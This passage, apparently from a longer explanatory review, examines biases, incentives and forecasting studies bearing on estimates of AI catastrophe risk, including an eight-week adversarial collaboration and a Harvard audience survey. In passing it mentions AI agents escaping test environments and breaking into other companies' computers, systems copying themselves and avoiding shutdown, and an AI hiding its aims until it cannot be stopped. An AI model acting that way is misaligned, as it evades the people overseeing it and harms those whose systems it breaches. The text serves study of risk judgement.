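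Newcomers could also adopt a famous researcher's estimate because of the researcher's reputation, without examining the reasons for it. Arepo thinks community members have absorbed instrumental convergence in roughly this way, though he says he is not an expert and is giving an impression from the work he has read. His essay appeared on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two of the community's main websites, so members do at least publish criticism of their central ideas. Researchers could measure deference by asking newcomers for an estimate before and after telling them what a prominent member thinks.

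Career and social incentives may also lead safety researchers to overestimate the risk. A researcher who decided that the danger was small might lose her job, her funding and many of her friends. This has probably influenced some researchers, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### Money on both sides

Critics often suspect that AI companies spread fear for profit. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers three versions of this suspicion, that companies want to advertise how powerful their products are, distract people from present harms, or persuade governments to allow only a few large firms to build AI. He rejects all three, partly because AI experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Dario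 Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear, but weaker evidence about when and how they choose to express it now, because a sincere belief can also be useful to a business. Coxon claimed that executives soften their language in the press, according to TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*. If he is right, they are giving up some of the supposed advertising value, but we have only his word for it.

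In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. His explanation, which does not require a plot, is that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of exceptionally clever men whose creations nobody else can understand, and has come to believe it. He therefore objects to the framing of the debate more than to any particular probability. He writes that journalists assume those who build AI must know best, and ask too little about where their claims come from. This could explain why the public listens to insiders, but it explains less about the fear itself, since Ball also mentions earlier warnings by Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who were not selling AI.

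Ball also reports a concern from Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert, that talk of extinction can draw attention away from present harms such as fraud, even if nobody intends it to. In the three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, participants remained more concerned about present problems after reading dramatic warnings, which is evidence against this effect in individual readers. But the experiments did not test how politicians and newspapers divide their limited time.

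Other groups have an interest in playing the risk down, because regulation could delay products and reduce the value of large investments. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and sort them into nine lines of attack on people who warn about AI, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". All nine became more frequent immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the accounts promoting them had links to the AI industry, political groups working for it, or the White House.

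Johnston chose accounts because they promoted this message, so his analysis cannot show what share of scepticism comes from people with something to gain. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, and he acknowledges that many well-funded groups promote concern about AI. Money does not explain every case on either side. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote "AI 2027", risked $2 million in equity so that he could criticise OpenAI freely after leaving it. Pinker and Ball have no obvious financial reason to dismiss the danger.

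Few of these influences have been tested on beliefs about AI catastrophe, and several could push estimates in either direction.

| Bias or influence | Direction it could push perceived risk | Tested on AI risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Over-detection of agents | Up | Not directly |
| Projection of human motives | Up if people imagine hostile motives, down if they imagine kind ones | Not on estimates of extinction |
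| Apocalyptic beliefs | Up, if people expect humans to cause the end or expect it soon | Partly, in a correlational survey that included AI |
| Repetition | Up for repeated warnings, down for repeated reassurance | Proposed, but no direct test known |
| Vivid scenarios | Up for stories of disaster, down for stories of success | No direct test known |
| Probability neglect | Up, if the true probability is low | No direct test known |
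| Self-selection | Up in groups that worry, down in groups that don't | Yes, surveys show large differences between groups |
| Mutual reinforcement and deference | Towards the view the group already holds | Observed in an ethnography, but not measured |
| Financial and career interests | Either way | Circumstantial evidence only |

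## What evidence of bias shows, and what improves judgement

People on each side of the argument about AI can attribute the other side's view to bias, but even if both sides are right about each other, we still don't know how dangerous AI is. A sceptic can say that worried people have absorbed too many stories about the end of the world, and a worried person can say that the sceptic is calm only because her colleagues are.

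### When the cause of a belief matters

A biased cause gives no reason to accept a belief, but the belief may still be true, just as a room may be at 20°C when its thermometer is stuck at 20°C. Philosophers call it the "genetic fallacy" to conclude that a belief is false because of where it came from. Yudkowsky gives the example of a novel about an asteroid that destroys civilisation. A critic may be right to call the novel apocalyptic and naive about technology, but anyone who wants to know the chance of a real asteroid strike has to study astronomy and the historical record.

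A biased cause weakens a belief as evidence if the person would have held the belief whether or not it was true. Someone who realises that she fears AI only because she saw *The Terminator* at nine should stop treating her fear as a reason to expect disaster. If she has since studied the argument about misaligned systems, remembering the film doesn't make that argument weaker. But she has reason to check its steps again, because she may have accepted them too easily the first time.

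A critic who attributes a person's belief to bias has to show that the bias produced the belief and would have done so whatever the facts were. Showing that the belief fits a known bias is not enough, because nearly any belief fits one, including, Yudkowsky warns, every uncomfortable truth.

### How much public calm should count

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, can show how much a bias matters. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is large and an 80% chance that it is small. She then notices that the public is calm. She assumes that people would probably notice a large risk, so she thinks calm is 20% likely if the risk is large and 95% likely if it is small. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

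In 1,000 worlds that fit her beliefs, the risk is large in 200, and the public is calm in 40 of those. The risk is small in the other 800, and the public is calm in 760 of them. The public is therefore calm in 800 worlds, and the risk is large in 40 of those 800, or 5%. As a formula:

P(large | calm) = (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 5%

She then learns about pluralistic ignorance and other reasons why people might stay calm despite danger, and decides that calm would be 90% likely even if the risk were large. The public is now calm in 180 of the 200 dangerous worlds, so her estimate becomes 180/940, or 19%.

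Public calm lowered her estimate from 20% to 5% without the bias, but barely lowers it with the bias. The estimate does not rise above 20%, because the bias only makes calm uninformative. Calm would be a sign of danger only if it were more likely under a large risk than under a small one. Experiments in which people ignore smoke do not show this, though it could be true if the companies with the most dangerous systems worked hardest to reassure everyone.

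She may also be unsure whether the bias is that strong. If she gives equal weight to the 20% and 90% figures, calm is 55% likely if the risk is large, and her estimate falls to about 13%. The right estimate depends on how strongly the bias affects people's views of AI, which nobody has measured.

The same reasoning applies to worry. Suppose people join a community because they are already afraid of AI, so that its members would have a 95% chance of being worried if the risk were large and a 90% chance if it were small. Learning that they are worried should raise an estimated probability of large risk only from 20% to 21%. Any good arguments they have count as separate evidence, as do a sceptic's.

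### Using biases against opponents

Yudkowsky thinks learning about biases can make people reason worse. Someone who knows more kinds of error has more ways to reject evidence she dislikes, and if she looks for errors only in her opponents' arguments, she will change her mind more slowly. He singles out research on overconfidence as tempting to misuse, because people can easily apply it to an opponent's certainty and forget their own.

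He advises critics to show that their opponents have the facts wrong before discussing their psychology. Some accusations of bias at least bring the discussion back to the facts. A critic who accuses someone of the conjunction fallacy has to say which details make the story improbable, and the other person can then defend those details. It is much harder to answer an accusation of being secretly afraid of death.

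His own chapter is easy to misuse in this way because he lists about ten biases that could explain why people do nothing about existential risks, but gives no similar list to explain why others might worry too much.

Motivated scepticism is the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that when people want to believe something, they ask whether the evidence allows them to, and when they don't want to believe it, they ask whether the evidence compels them to.

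In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tested this in two experiments with 262 students from introductory political science courses. The students gave their views on gun control and affirmative action. On one issue, they chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, knowing only which organisation each came from. On the other, they rated the strength of four arguments for and four against. The researchers asked them to be even-handed and told them they would have to explain the issue to other students afterwards.

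The students who did best on a quiz about politics were the most one-sided, and 70–75% of the arguments they chose to read came from groups they agreed with. For example, knowledgeable opponents of gun control typically read six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. They also spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and mostly used the time to think of objections. After rating a balanced set of arguments about affirmative action, the most knowledgeable third held views about 27% more extreme than before. Students who had rated the arguments even-handedly did not become more extreme.

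If AI researchers behave like these students, their expertise could make them better at defending the views they already hold, whether optimistic or pessimistic. But the students were judging policies, not estimating a probability, and Taber and Lodge acknowledge that many earlier attempts to find this kind of polarisation had failed. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three large survey experiments, one on gun control, and found no sign that evidence against people's views made them hold those views more strongly.

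There is also evidence that facts can change firmly held beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* builds on earlier experiments in which a chatbot discussed a conspiracy theory with each believer and responded to that person's reasons for believing it. These conversations substantially reduced belief, and they also worked when people thought the chatbot was a human. A similar conversation about AI risk would be harder because people disagree about the facts of future AI, whereas the chatbot could cite established facts against a false conspiracy theory.

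Taber and Lodge also partly defend their students. Someone who has thought about a question for years may have good reason to trust her conclusion over a new argument, especially one from an opponent who wants to win. But if she reads every new fact as support for her view, no evidence could correct her. An AI laboratory could test its staff by giving them two arguments with the same flaw, one concluding that a system is safe and the other that it is dangerous. If the staff find the flaw much more often in one argument than in the other, they are not judging the two evenly.

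### Attempts to correct biases

Telling people about a bias is often not enough to remove it. Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was more predictable than it was. Yudkowsky describes a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, based on a real legal case in which a blocked drawbridge caused a flood. The city had decided not to pay someone to watch the bridge. Participants had to call this decision negligent if the city could have foreseen a flood risk above 10%.

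Among participants who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to need precautions. Among those who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% called the city negligent. A third group knew about the flood but was told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them called the city negligent, so the instructions made no real difference.

Hindsight bias could distort the lessons people draw from an AI accident. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the warnings about its rubber seals looked obvious. Yudkowsky points out that engineers could have prevented the disaster only by acting on every warning that seemed as serious, because they didn't know which one mattered. Similarly, before blaming a company for ignoring signs that its AI agents might escape, investigators should ask how many equally worrying signs came to nothing. A forecaster who is surprised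 by a jump in AI's abilities may also later remember having expected it, and so see no reason to change how she makes predictions.

Training reduces overconfidence more than instructions do, but not enough. In Alpert and Raiffa's study, training cut the share of true answers that fell outside people's 98% ranges from 34% to 19%, where good calibration would produce 2%. Stronger wording did little for another group, who were asked for "astonishingly low" and "astonishingly high" values and still gave ranges that missed the true answer 38% of the time.

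Roy-Stang and Davies collect remedies for many of the biases they discuss. Some have support from experiments, while others are only suggestions.

| Bias | Remedy | Evidence they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight bias | Write down the reasons for a prediction and reread them afterwards | Reduced the bias in laboratory research |
| Conjunction fallacy | Small rewards for correct answers | Errors fell from 58% to 33% |
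| Conjunction fallacy | Discuss the answer with other people | Errors fell to 34% with one other person and 17% with two |
| Anchoring | List reasons why the anchor is irrelevant | Reduced the bias in an experiment |
| Following the crowd | Warn people about the influence of others | Failed in a study of financial decisions |
| Following the crowd | Write down one's own view before hearing others' | Proposed but untested |
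| Scope neglect | Require estimates of how many people each option would affect | Proposed, with no direct test cited |
| Framing (responding to how a choice is worded) | None found | None |

The successful remedies mostly make people do something, such as write down their reasons or argue against their first answer. Rewards have a mixed record. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in China that offered participants the equivalent of three months' salary without eliminating their errors. Perhaps money makes people more careful with problems they know how to solve, but doesn't help when they lack a method. If so, people would not judge AI risk any better just because human survival is at stake.

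Most of these experiments used puzzles or predictions with known answers, and none concerned AI catastrophe. Coleman and colleagues ran the closest test, in which they taught people to multiply probability by severity. The lesson did not change how people wanted to divide resources.

AI companies could correct their schedules more easily than their estimates of takeover risk. In a study of psychology students, theses took an average of 55 days to finish, 22 days longer than the students had expected and a week longer than their worst-case predictions. Roy-Stang and Davies recommend finding at least five similar past projects and using their median duration as the time within which the new project has an even chance of being finished. A company could use this to judge whether it will finish its safety tests before a planned release. The method cannot be used to estimate the probability of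 AI takeover, because there are no past cases.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Longer discussion might improve judgement even if brief training does little. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results.

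The institute recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by members of the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks they read background material and debated online and in video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

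They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, either the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. This definition leaves out a future in which billions of people live comfortably but permanently under an AI's control.

| Group | Median before | Median after |
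|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Even its fall from 25% may have had little to do with the debate, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

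Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about the next few years also explains little of it. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

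The two groups disagreed much more about the distant future. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40%. Much of the difference in their estimates for 2100 was therefore about when things would go wrong. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

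These views came partly from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from what happened to other species when humans arrived, such as the extinction of large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

Readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about how to interpret this. One thought that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a theory to explain it, so the concerned group had to rely on longer arguments. Another replied that long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records is probably too weak. The second reader has a point, but the forecasters earned those records on questions about the next year or two.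 Superforecasters had also been badly wrong about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad.

Failing to agree does not show that either group was biased. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on such projects in other fields. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Public debates about AI seem to follow a similar pattern to the institute's project. *Why They Disagree* (2025) found that leading optimists and pessimists on Lex Fridman's podcast disagreed mainly about causes and predictions rather than moral values.

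One result suggests that people were influenced by their own side. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new evidence, but could not rule out that participants would simply defer to their peers.

The sceptics said that theory did not persuade them but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. AI agents have since escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' computers. Asking the same 11 people for new estimates would be a good test of whether such evidence does change their minds.

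### One evening at Harvard

A much shorter discussion changed people's views more. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a talk of about 13 minutes at Harvard, based on the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

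Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, asking how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 89 answered both surveys, and their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose among seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value, so the median rose 20 points by moving from the 40–60% range to the next one up. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one, and 54 did not change their answer.

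How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Did not move | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. The fall among experts means little because it comes from only two people. Everyone also rated their own expertise, and did so after the event, when the talk could have changed how much they thought they had known.

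Before the talk, attendees who were more familiar with the subject did not give significantly higher or lower estimates than the others. By contrast, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. The difference may come from who attended, since newcomers who doubted the danger had little reason to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

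Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study, so he helped to measure how persuasive he had been. The anonymous survey and published figures limit how much this could have affected the results. The paper's stated limitations include a self-selected audience and possible pressure to give higher answers. There was also no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

It is also unclear whether the event improved anyone's judgement. Newcomers may have changed their estimates most because they had the most to learn, or because they had not yet heard the best counterarguments. The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimates rose from 17% to 28%. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity, but it could equally be overconfidence after an hour on a question that nobody can answer. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares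 or a sceptic such as Narayanan under the same conditions. If the sceptic's audience lowered their estimates as much as Soares's audience raised theirs, the change would depend mainly on who was speaking.

### Relying less on intuition

Neither warnings nor debate reliably corrects people's intuitions, so procedures that depend less on intuition may work better. One is to ask the same question in several formats, because the public's estimates of extinction risk fell enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the format and the examples. A pollster could ask half the sample for percentages and the other half for odds, then publish both results. Someone could also check her own estimate by writing it as a percentage, as odds and as an expected number of deaths, then separately estimating the chance of survival. If her answers conflict, she has reason not to rely on any one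 of them, though she still won't know which is right.

Another is to say in advance what would change one's mind. Rosenberg and colleagues give a numerical illustration. A concerned participant thinks there is a 25% chance of catastrophe, and a 20% chance of some event, which might be a breakthrough in alignment. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. These figures are consistent because they average out to her present estimate:

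0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Someone who puts the risk from advanced AI at 25% contradicts herself if she says that a safety breakthrough would reassure her but that its absence would leave her estimate unchanged. The same goes for a sceptic who says that a serious AI escape would alarm him but that years without one would not reassure him at all. Writing their estimates down beforehand also makes it harder for either of them to claim later that they had expected whatever happened.

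*Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that forecasting tournaments should reward people for identifying early-warning indicators. It adds that forecasts of short-term events help only if those events lead towards catastrophe and suggest something people can do about it. For AI, people would also have to agree on the exact wording of each indicator and on who decides whether it has occurred, or they will argue about whether each incident counts. There might be no warning to record if a system hid its aims until it could no longer be stopped.

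People can also agree on how high a risk must be to justify action without agreeing on its probability. One of the institute's sceptics thought that the same policies were called for whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Two people who would each support a safety measure whenever the risk exceeded 1% don't need to settle whether it is 2% or 20%.

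Roy-Stang and Davies suggest asking leading AI companies for if-then commitments, which state beforehand what a company will do if its systems gain a certain ability. For instance, a company could promise not to release any model that, in tests, can copy itself to outside computers until it has shown it can prevent this. Such a limit is easier to set before a valuable product is waiting for release. A company under pressure from competitors might still reinterpret the limit or choose easy tests, so people with nothing to gain from the release should do the testing. Even then, the commitment works only for abilities that someone thought to test for and that the tests can detect.
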